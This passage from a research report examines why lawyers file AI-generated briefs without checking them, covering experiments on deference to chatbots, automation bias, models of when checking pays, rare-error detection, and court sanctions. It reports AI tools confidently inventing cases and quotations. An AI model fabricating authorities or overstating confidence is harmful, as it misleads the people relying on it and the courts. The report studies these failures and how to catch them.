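| Followed its right answers after consulting it | 80% | 67% |
| Followed its wrong answers after consulting it | 75% | 72% |
| Regular users' correct answers when it was wrong | 20% | 12% |

The time limit made people less accurate, with or without the chatbot, but it did not make them more likely to consult the chatbot or accept its wrong answers. People with unlimited time accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers they received, so haste cannot have been the main reason they did so.

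This is the best available test of haste, and it suggests that a longer deadline alone would not have helped many of the lawyers who blamed a short one. The comparison is imperfect because someone with 30 seconds has to spend some of them typing to the chatbot, so the limit discourages consulting it as well as checking its answers. A lawyer with a brief due tomorrow saves hours by using AI and would need hours to read every case, so the deadline encourages using AI but discourages checking it.

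In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some people money for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. Scientific American reports that these people deferred to the faulty chatbot less, but still did so sometimes. Because they got both payment and feedback, it is hard to say which had more effect. This matters for lawyers, who have plenty to lose from a mistake but rarely get feedback, so a lawyer whose false citation goes unnoticed has no reason to change anything.

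Across all three experiments, participants accepted the chatbot's wrong reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026).

Chatbots can give wrong answers confidently without being instructed to. John and colleagues gave three AI tools 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a rating of nine or ten on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The researchers had told the tools to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings. Even so, a lawyer who checked only the answers that sounded uncertain would have missed these errors.

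### Warnings that worked for one task and not another

Courts and bar associations have mostly responded to false citations by warning lawyers about them. Researchers at Boston University tested a similar warning on students. They told the students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then asked them to use it for both kinds of task.

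Scientific American reports that the warned students were significantly more likely to verify the summaries. On the mathematics problems, the warning had no significant effect and few students checked. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, said that "competing pressures" and trust in AI for certain tasks had overridden the warning.

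Scientific American does not give the number of students or the size of the effect, so the study is useful mainly for the contrast between the tasks. The same students received both warnings on the same occasion, so general carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference. They seem to have acted on the warning that matched what they already suspected. Similarly, a lawyer who has heard about invented cases may look up each case name but still trust the tool's quotations.

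The students' remarks about time are weaker evidence, like lawyers' own explanations. The researchers do not seem to have tested these remarks by varying the time limit.

A warning can also change people's opinion of AI without protecting them from a particular false statement. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested a message meant to lower trust in AI-generated information before people read any. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the message lowered general trust in AI as a source, but false AI-generated content influenced people's reasoning as much as before. This is consistent with *Kaur v. Desso*, in which Desmarais knew that AI tools invent quotations but still filed four invented ones.

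### How the experiments differ from legal practice

In the Los Angeles trial, the website asked about every requirement in turn, so a student could not finish a case properly without considering each one. A lawyer reviewing a brief gets no such prompts. In *Lacey*, neither Keech nor Copeland checked the citations, and each assumed that someone else had. The trial therefore measures how well people check once they have started, but many of the court cases involve lawyers who never checked at all.

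Checking was also easier for the students than it is for lawyers. The students knew what kinds of defect to look for, and they could open the evidence with one click in a file of about 55 pages. A lawyer checking whether 20 cases support a brief has to find and read 20 opinions. Lawyers would therefore probably catch a smaller share of misrepresented authorities than the students caught of the assistant's mistakes. They should do better on invented cases if they search for them.

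The effect of experience is harder to predict. The court's attorneys have often handled hundreds of these cases, while the students had 80 minutes of training. Experience should help reviewers recognise a wrong answer, but it can also lead them to check only what looks odd, as Cooper did in *Lexos*.

The students also had little at stake. Worledge and colleagues paid them with $100 gift cards and dinner, and they faced no penalty for a careless answer, whereas a lawyer can lose a client or a licence. People with more to lose might take more care, and the money in Shaw and Nave's third experiment may have had some effect of this kind. But another experiment, described by Scientific American, suggests that taking a task seriously is not enough to stop people from accepting bad feedback. In a simulated drone attack, participants classified images of people as civilians or enemy fighters and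 decided whether to fire a missile. Their first judgements were mostly accurate. A robot then gave them random feedback, and when it contradicted their judgements, they changed their minds in most cases. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, said that the participants "were really trying".

Real judges, however, often override a machine's advice. Many American courts give judges a computer-generated score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Legal professionals therefore do not always defer to machines, though there is little evidence on whether the overrides make decisions better or worse.

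Differences between the two situations could explain the contrast. A judge sees the defendant, knows things the score leaves out, and would have to make the decision anyway. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for authorities often has no opinion yet about which cases exist, so the answer has nothing to contradict. A risk score is also just a number or category, whereas a fabricated citation comes with a plausible name, a court and often a quotation.

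All these experiments lasted a few hours at most, and people who use a tool for months may learn where it fails or stop checking its output. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of their assistant at the Los Angeles court, where the reviewers would handle a real caseload.

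## Explanations for why checking is skipped

Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that haste alone can't explain why lawyers file unchecked citations. Lawyers, judges and researchers have offered four other explanations: old habits of carelessness, ignorance of how AI tools work, misplaced trust in polished text, and the assumption that someone else has checked. Each predicts something different about who makes these errors and when.

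### Carelessness that AI made visible

Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* quotes Charlotin as saying that most cases are just mistakes, but that many involve sloppy or reckless lawyers who "would have gotten away before that". In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer argues that AI has exposed a checking problem that already existed. The lawyer says that litigators have for decades reused old arguments with the citations already in them and relied on headnotes, the short summaries printed above a decision, without reading the decision itself.

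If so, the sanctioned lawyers' older briefs should also contain errors, but of a different kind. A citation copied from a textbook or an old brief nearly always refers to a real case, so a lawyer who didn't read the case risked citing an outdated or irrelevant decision. The same lawyer using a chatbot risks citing a case that doesn't exist, which an opponent can discover in a minute.

LoDuca fits this account, since he had trusted his colleague's work for 25 years before *Mata*. Invented citations also predate chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 order from a federal court in Puerto Rico that discusses one. But nobody appears to have tested the explanation by comparing the sanctioned lawyers' earlier briefs with other lawyers' briefs. One lawyer replied to the Slaw article that they had never seen such habits in more than three decades of practice. A clean disciplinary record like Howe's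 doesn't rule out the explanation, because under it, earlier errors would have gone unnoticed.

### Not knowing what the tool does

According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the first wave of sanctions cases repeatedly said they were "unaware" that AI could make things up, or mistook the tool for a legal database like Westlaw. If ignorance were the main cause, each lawyer would make the mistake only once, and publicity would gradually end the problem.

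Later cases do not fit that prediction. Scientific American describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in "the very next sentence". More generally, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that even people who don't use generative AI know it makes mistakes.

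A more plausible explanation is that a lawyer may know that AI makes mistakes but not how often a particular tool makes them on a particular task. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then relies on it to draft arguments from long ones. Williams also notes that the law firm's verification policy in *Withers* did not specify how much checking the tool and task needed. Not knowing the error rate is a poor excuse for citing an invented case, and a better one for misrepresenting an authority. A lawyer can look up every citation, but few have time to reread every decision in full, and they have little evidence about which ones to reread.

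### Polished text that passes for careful work

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, is much older than chatbots. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had already documented it in aviation. In legal work, the bias could arise because confident prose and correctly formatted citations suggest that a draft's author has read the cases, which was usually a reasonable inference before AI.

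If this explanation is right, people will check what looks wrong and accept the rest. Some respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* said that they looked for "suspicious" results before verifying anything, much as Cooper did when he read the brief in *Lexos*. Trust should also depend on a person's attitude to AI. In an experiment described in Scientific American, participants classified images using advice that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the advice came from AI, people with a more favourable view of AI did worse. There was no such difference among those who thought it came from humans.

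Automation bias explains the behaviour of the person using the AI better than that of colleagues who later read the draft. In *Lacey*, Copeland's email did not tell Vahedy and Keech that he had used AI, so they were probably not deferring to it. The polished text may still have misled them by making Copeland's work look careful.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough, because the design of the system and the organisation around it also cause the bias. The Alabama lawyer's second filing supports that doubt.

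### Each person assumes that someone else has checked

Lawyers at both firms in *Lacey* made this assumption. If divided responsibility is the cause, adding lawyers will not help much, and errors will get through mainly when one person or firm hands work to another.

*Lacey* is the clearest example because the other explanations fit it badly. Copeland knew that AI invents sources, and Vahedy carefully checked the cases he had found himself. Research on visual search offers weak support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that working in pairs did not help people find rare targets. The support is weak because both people in each pair were searching, whereas in *Lacey* nobody was checking the fabricated citations.

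Divided responsibility can't explain errors by lawyers who do everything themselves. Lawyers working alone made up about half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's count, though some of them may buy drafts from freelancers. Divided responsibility also doesn't fully explain errors in shared work, because someone must first pass on the citations without checking them.

### When checking pays the lawyer

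A simple model treats checking as a financial decision. Checking a whole brief pays the lawyer when:

P × d × L > C

P is the chance that the draft contains at least one false citation, and d is the chance that someone catches it after filing. L is the lawyer's loss if that happens, and C is the cost of checking. The model assumes that a check finds every false citation.

Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each costs $30 to check (six minutes at $300 an hour), and d is 0.5. C is then $600. These values are only illustrative, but the two values of P come from the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for two ChatGPT models. The smaller loss in the table equals the penalty in *Mata*, and the larger is close to what the two firms paid in *Lacey*.

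| P | L | Expected loss without checking | Does a $600 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | $5,000 | about $1,860 | Yes |
| 22% | $5,000 | about $550 | No |
| 22% | $30,000 | about $3,300 | Yes |

With a $5,000 loss, checking pays only if P is above 24%. With a $30,000 loss, it pays if P is above 4%.

Lawyers decide whether to check based on how likely they think a fabricated citation is. A lawyer who puts the probability at 2% sees an expected loss of $50 and has no financial reason to spend $600 on checking. Ignorance of the problem, automation bias and the belief that a colleague has already checked all make the probability seem lower than it is. A deadline raises the cost of checking, because the lawyer has other urgent uses for the time.

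The incentive to check is much weaker for misrepresented authorities. Suppose that reading the decisions properly costs $150 each, or $3,000 for the brief, and that opponents and judges notice only one misrepresentation in ten. Even if the draft is certain to contain one, and the loss if it is noticed is L = $5,000, the expected loss is $500. A lawyer who cared only about money would at most look up the cases, without reading them.

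The model leaves out most of the good reasons to check. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry whether or not the lawyer benefits from it. L covers only the lawyer's own loss, although a false citation can also lose the client's case, add to the opponent's legal fees and waste the court's time. Damage to a lawyer's reputation belongs in L, but it is hard to measure and could easily exceed the fine. Many lawyers presumably check because they think it is their job, and would do so even if skipping the check were better for them under the model.

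*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing because the risks of fines, malpractice claims and lost reputation already outweigh the effort of checking. The model gives the same result if d and L are large enough. But the paper cites court sanctions and certification rules as evidence, and these do not show how many lawyers check.

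### How a better tool can lead to more false citations

In the first two rows of the table, the lawyer stops checking because the tool has improved. Suppose 100 lawyers each file a 20-citation brief and behave exactly as the model predicts. They all check when using the worse tool, so no false citations reach the court, but none of them check when using the better tool, and about 22 of the briefs contain at least one false citation.

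That result depends on treating the check as all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the worker choose how many minutes to spend. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Each extra minute therefore adds less than the one before. An error costs R minutes to fix if the worker finds it and c minutes if it gets out. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above:

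κ / (c − R)

If errors take five minutes to find, ten to fix and 600 to deal with later, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. In this model, as the tool improves towards that rate, a worker who knows its true error rate spends less time checking, so errors still get through in 0.85% of drafts. The work gets faster, but it contains fewer errors only once the tool's error rate falls below 0.85%.

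Workers who trust the tool too much do make things worse. In the same example, someone who thinks a tool is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a total loss of 33.5 minutes, provided the tool is bad enough that even this person does some checking. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the model's logic but is weak evidence about lawyers.

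Lijo also calculates how much experience would justify not checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a worker would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few lawyers who rely on the ABA's allowance for experience with a tool will have a record like that for one type of brief.

Law firms face a related problem when they pay someone else to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. When errors are rare, a partner learns little about whether a junior lawyer checked a brief from the fact that it has no errors, because an unchecked brief will usually be accurate too.

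### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that when AI saves lawyers time, it also increases their need to check its output by hand, so its net value will often be negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that AI models cannot determine whether a statement is true, while lawyers must stand behind everything they give a court. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this argument a hypothesis. *Caveat Lector* (2024) advised lawyers to compare the cost of checking AI text with the cost of writing it without AI.

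One hypothesis is that a lawyer who checks everything in an AI-drafted filing saves almost no time. If that is right, it helps explain why lawyers skip the check, because they can get the promised time savings only by not checking.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI tool that does a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours and returns an answer with 25 citations. It estimates that confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Ignoring the time spent using the tool, the lawyer saves time only if checking takes less than 24 minutes per case. Two-minute lookups would take 50 minutes in total, so the lawyer would still save more than nine hours. Spending half an hour on each case would take twelve and a half hours, longer than doing the research by hand.

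But a careful lawyer doing the research by hand would also read the cases, so the ten hours should include that time. AI can still save the time spent finding them and writing the first draft. Checking takes longer than drafting mainly when the tool creates extra work, for example by inventing cases or citing many that the lawyer would not have chosen. The lawyer who replied to the Slaw article pointed out that it can take a long time to establish that a case doesn't exist. The person checking must then find a real authority or drop the point.

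Checking is quicker when the lawyer already knows the authorities or the software shows the relevant passage beside each claim. The law students in the Los Angeles trial had links to such passages, and they worked faster with AI even though they checked its output. The Slaw writer argues that editing is faster than drafting and fairly objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data, but gives no timings either.

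Lijo reviews figures for other kinds of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI test of AI on tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's announcement said that AI could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed every answer and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if every answer had been perfect, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

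Checking therefore used up most, but not all, of the advertised saving. Yuvaraj's conclusion is reasonable for a brief full of unfamiliar cases but probably too strong for legal work in general. Cheaper drafting could also increase the total amount of checking. Liu and colleagues expect it to lead to more filings, which opponents and courts would have to check even if each contained fewer errors.

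### Why people miss rare errors

People who do check are more likely to miss an error if errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people looked for a target that was present in some trials. They missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts also miss things more often when those things are rare, even in their own jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 breast scans, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer,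 and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed during normal work. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists probably had more reason to be careful during normal work, when they thought all the scans came from real patients.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, and time limits made no significant difference. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published research may exaggerate the effect.

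Boredom may be another cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, regularly asked 60 people doing a search task whether they had been thinking about it. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

Finding a shape on a screen is very different from reading a court decision. Comparing fingerprints is more like checking a quotation against its source, and *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* reports the same pattern in that task. Participants missed 29% of targets when targets and non-targets were equally common, and 13% when targets were more common. Trainees' and novices' miss rates did not differ significantly.

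In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the worse model got about one citation in 15 wrong and the better one about one in 81. Both rates are in the range where this effect matters. Someone who has just opened 30 genuine cases may be slow to believe that the next one is invented. When Schwartz could not find *Varghese*, he explained the failure away because he expected the case to be real.

This effect alone is unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a better tool, unless the lawyer stops checking altogether. If people missed 16% of the worse model's false citations and 30% of the better model's, as in the laboratory, about 1.1% of the worse model's citations and 0.4% of the better model's would still be false after checking.

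### Failing to try and being unable to tell

An invented case in a filed brief usually means that nobody tried to look it up, since the search takes no special skill. The financial model is most useful for this kind of error, where it makes sense to ask why the lawyer made no effort.

When a brief misrepresents a real case, it is harder to tell why the lawyer missed the error. The lawyer may not have opened the case, or may have read it and misunderstood it. Recognising that a case was decided on a narrower point than the brief claims can require experience in that area of law. Williams writes that reviewers can spot a fabricated citation but will struggle to detect a misinterpretation. A higher fine might persuade a lawyer to read the case, but a lawyer without the necessary expertise could still miss the error.

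Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams points out that nothing in a draft shows that a controlling decision is missing, so a lawyer can find out only by redoing the research. A lawyer could check every citation in such a draft and still file a misleading argument. A New York judge has identified these omissions as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may ignore state appeals court decisions that the judge must follow.

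The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study were looking for cancers and could recognise them, but still missed many because cancers were rare among the cases they read. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce this effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven other remedies, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right.

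Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to measure how many their staff miss. A law firm could do the same by planting a few false citations in internal drafts and, before filing, removing any that reviewers missed. In the laboratory, the bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there. That would be a smaller problem for a law firm, because checking the decision again would settle most false alarms about a quotation or a case name.

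## Whether sanctions and court rules have changed behaviour

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the same lawyer, or others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. Since 2025, some judges have decided that small fines are not enough and have imposed much heavier penalties. Courts and bar authorities have also proposed new rules for everyone who files court papers. The rise in penalties is much easier to trace than any change in how much lawyers check their citations.

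### Johnson v. Dunn and the case against fines

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reviewed earlier penalties in July 2025. Of the eight cases she listed, seven had fines between $500 and $5,000, and the eighth, *Lacey*, had a fine of $31,100.

The lawyers before her worked for a large firm, Butler Snow, and were defending the former head of Alabama's prison system. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two legal points and put five false citations in two motions. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, then signed and filed them. He read Reeves's additions for typing errors and said he did not typically check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the group, assumed that others verified citations. Lawyers for the prisoner on the other side exposed the false ones.

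The lawyers in *Lacey* could partly blame a misunderstanding between two firms. These three lawyers worked together, had access to Westlaw, and had received a firm-wide email in June 2023 warning that AI output can look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wrong. Their firm's policy required written permission to use AI and a full check of the results.

Manasco concluded that fines and embarrassment were not working, because otherwise "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also pointed out that a fine has little effect when the client keeps the lawyer on, as the state had. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to the client, opposing lawyer and judge in every case they were handling.

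The judge stopped short of suspending the lawyers. Butler Snow and an outside firm had reviewed every filing with citations that the group had made in Alabama's federal courts since April 2023, and the results reassured her that other cases were not at risk. She did not sanction Butler Snow, which she thought had made reasonable efforts to prevent the mistake.

### Larger fines and suspensions

According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, an Illinois judge ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and one lawyer to pay $10,000 at the end of 2025, after a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority misrepresented the law in 14 places.

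In March 2026 Judge Bush of the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026). Their briefs in three appeals over a city fireworks show contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The lawyers also had to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeals and twice its costs. Bush set the fines that high because the misconduct covered three cases and because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

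*Whiting* is a poor guide to what an ordinary careless lawyer can expect. The court ordered Irion and Egli to say whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. They refused and argued that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Both had also been disciplined before. Tennessee's highest court censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a federal court suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying to it. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges did not expressly find that AI had produced the false citations.

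Suspension threatens a lawyer's income more directly than most fines do. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026. Their briefs cited nonexistent cases and included invented quotations, which the lawyers later called typos. Five days later, Judge Aycock imposed her two-year bans in *Withers*.

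### Courts that stayed lenient

The largest penalties grew, but small ones remained common. These federal appeals decisions all date from 2026:

| Date | Case and court | Errors in the briefs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | *Fletcher*, Fifth Circuit | 16 invented quotations and 5 other misrepresentations | $2,500 |
| 13 March | *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit | More than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus fees and double costs |
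| 30 March | *Dec v. Mullin*, Seventh Circuit | Two nonexistent cases and a false quotation | Admonishment |
| By 2 June | *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, Seventh Circuit | About half the cited cases nonexistent or falsely labelled | $5,000 |
| 3 June | *LNU v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | Nonexistent cases and invented quotations | Suspension of two lawyers |
| 16 July | *Romero*, Seventh Circuit | "An astonishing number" of errors, according to one judge | A general reminder to lawyers |

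In *Dec*, the lawyer denied using AI when the judges asked, then wrote to admit copying the cases from another brief that nobody could locate. According to the National Law Review, the court stopped at an admonishment because the errors were unintentional, the lawyer was sorry, and the invented cases supported an undisputed legal standard. Manasco had refused to treat that last point as mitigating in *Johnson*.

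The errors in *Perez-Castillo* were far more extensive. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the court could trace almost none of the quotations to a real case. The court fined the attorney, according to Sawicki's *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (2026).

*Romero*, a case about the interest rate on a bankrupt homeowner's unpaid property taxes, is harder to explain. Credit Slips' *A Light Tap on the Wrist for AI Use Misuse?* (2026) reports that the homeowner's lawyer found invented quotations in the other side's brief and asked the court to strike parts of it, but conceded that the quotations had not materially affected the appeal. The majority reminded lawyers to take care and did not name the one responsible.

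Accounts differ on whether the dissenting judge, David Hamilton, wanted a sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* quotes him as writing that sanctions "would be appropriate here", while Credit Slips says only that he possibly wanted to go further. The library's post also contains the sentence "I'd lean into that idea in the conclusion", which looks like a chatbot's editing advice left in by mistake, so the quotation about sanctions needs checking against the opinion. Both sources quote his complaint about "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations".

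In April 2026, Bobb had suggested in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* that the Sixth Circuit punished errors that did wide harm, while the Seventh admonished a lawyer whose errors were few and harmless. *Romero* only partly fits that description, because the errors may have been harmless but were not few.

Trial judges have followed the milder approach too. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reports that an Indiana judge cut a recommended $7,500 penalty to $2,000. A Maine judge imposed no fine but ordered the lawyer to take a course on AI and set up "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). That order may be more useful than a small fine because it requires the firm to change how it works, but only if somebody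 later makes sure the firm follows the procedures.

### Lawyers who did it again after a warning

Warnings and the threat of penalties do not reliably make lawyers careful, even those already in trouble over false citations. Failla recounts one example in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark infringement case. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who represented the defendant Affable, filed a brief with at least 13 nonexistent cases and false quotations from eight real ones. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and could not verify some citations, then repeatedly asked MacMull to check his new draft.

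Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His answer attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear in that decision. She found the words in an online article about the case. On 18 July she told him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed brief that cited an invented case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had correctly cited the real *Himmelstein* decision in an earlier letter.

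Feldman said that he had put the first brief's citations through three rounds of AI review. He said that for the last brief he listed the cases in a spreadsheet and downloaded them, but checked only the form of the citations. Judge Failla disbelieved much of this. If it is true, the warnings led him to add a clerical step but not to read the cases.

In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a decision on the merits. She had considered lesser penalties but concluded that Feldman would probably do the same again. Clients are generally bound by what their lawyers do, but Affable had not written the briefs, and Manasco had declined to punish a client who knew nothing about the false citations. Other courts have also been milder with lawyers like Feldman. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a similar pattern in another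 New York case, *LeTennier*, where the penalty for the false citations was $5,000.

W. Perry Hall, an Alabama lawyer, apologised for false citations and then cited more of them. The Alabama Supreme Court case, *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), arose from a dispute over two family trusts. ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* reports that both of Hall's briefs contained misquoted and fictitious cases, and that he tried to withdraw when the court ordered him to explain. He admitted at the hearing that he had used AI. He apparently used it for his apology too, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*.

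A divided court dismissed the appeal, so Hall's clients lost their chance to have it heard. Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026) lists Hall's penalties: $17,200 towards the other side's fees, double the costs of the appeal, and a ban on filing anything in that court without another lawyer's signature. The second signature will help only if that lawyer opens the cited cases, which Cranford did not do before signing the *Johnson* motions.

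Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), had also received a warning. In June 2025, a Texas magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in a different case. He did not fine her, but said that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. Hersh swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later, she filed the brief with 16 invented quotations. Elrod does not say that the earlier case involved AI.

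Hersh's brief was part of an appeal against sanctions on a colleague. Irion and Egli were also appealing against sanctions, and Feldman's false quotation was in a letter asking the judge not to sanction him. All four were writing about sanctions, so they almost certainly knew that courts impose them and are unlikely to have simply needed another reminder.

These are extreme cases, though, and lawyers who became careful after a first warning do not appear in later opinions. In Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, only five lawyers turned up more than once. Her data ended in October 2025, so many of the others had little time to be caught again.

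### How much candour helped

In *After the Hallucination*, Adam Feldman (2026) examined what lawyers did after the errors came to light in 100 of the most recent resolved US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. (Feldman is a legal analyst, not the lawyer in *Flycatcher*.) For a stricter sample, he kept cases with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough information about the lawyer's response.

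The seriousness of the original error affected the penalty most, and nearly every serious error led to a serious penalty. Serious penalties were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or added new errors, and much less common when they promptly admitted the mistake.

This does not prove that admitting a mistake reduces the penalty. Lawyers with one wrong citation may find it easier to confess than lawyers with twenty, and they would probably have been penalised less anyway. The descriptions of candour also come largely from the judges' opinions, and a judge who has decided on a heavy sanction has a reason to describe the lawyer's excuses in detail.

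Some judges have said that a lawyer's candour affects the sanction. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed less if Hersh had been more forthcoming. Hersh had first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges searched the free databases she named and did not find the quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes an opinion about another lawyer whose supposed corrections misled the court again. The *Johnson* lawyers were removed from the case and reprimanded even though they had admitted everything within three days of the judge's order.

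Treating lawyers leniently when they admit errors encourages them to withdraw false citations quickly, which saves opponents and judges time. But it also gives them less reason to check before filing, because a lawyer who expects an apology to be enough has less to fear from being caught. Courts could limit this effect by reserving leniency for lawyers who report an error before anyone else notices it.

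### Rules for everyone who files

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Elrod recounts that 13 judges, professors and lawyers commented. Many said that Rule 11 and its equivalent for appeals already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

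In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse but that the existing rules were "well equipped" to deal with it. Both can be true, since a rule may be adequate to punish misconduct without preventing it.

The argument for certification is that it makes lawyers think about checking citations just before they file. It also makes a false statement easier to punish. A lawyer who certified that every case had been checked cannot later say that a colleague was supposed to do it, which would have been useful in *Lacey*.

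A rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is weaker. Cranford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, so he could have certified in good faith that the motions contained no AI-generated text. Disclosure is also becoming less informative because standard legal research and cite-checking products now include AI, so careful lawyers will increasingly have to disclose using it, as careless ones will.

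Proposals in two large states avoid this difficulty by making lawyers responsible for the citations, whoever or whatever produced them. Demir still described both as proposals in October 2026:

- The State Bar of California wants to amend its rule on candour so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Unlike the usual candour rule, this would cover a lawyer who believed in an invented case and never looked it up.
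- In Texas, whoever signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Because this includes quotations and holdings, it covers errors that a search for the case name would miss. It could also cause disputes, since lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a court held.

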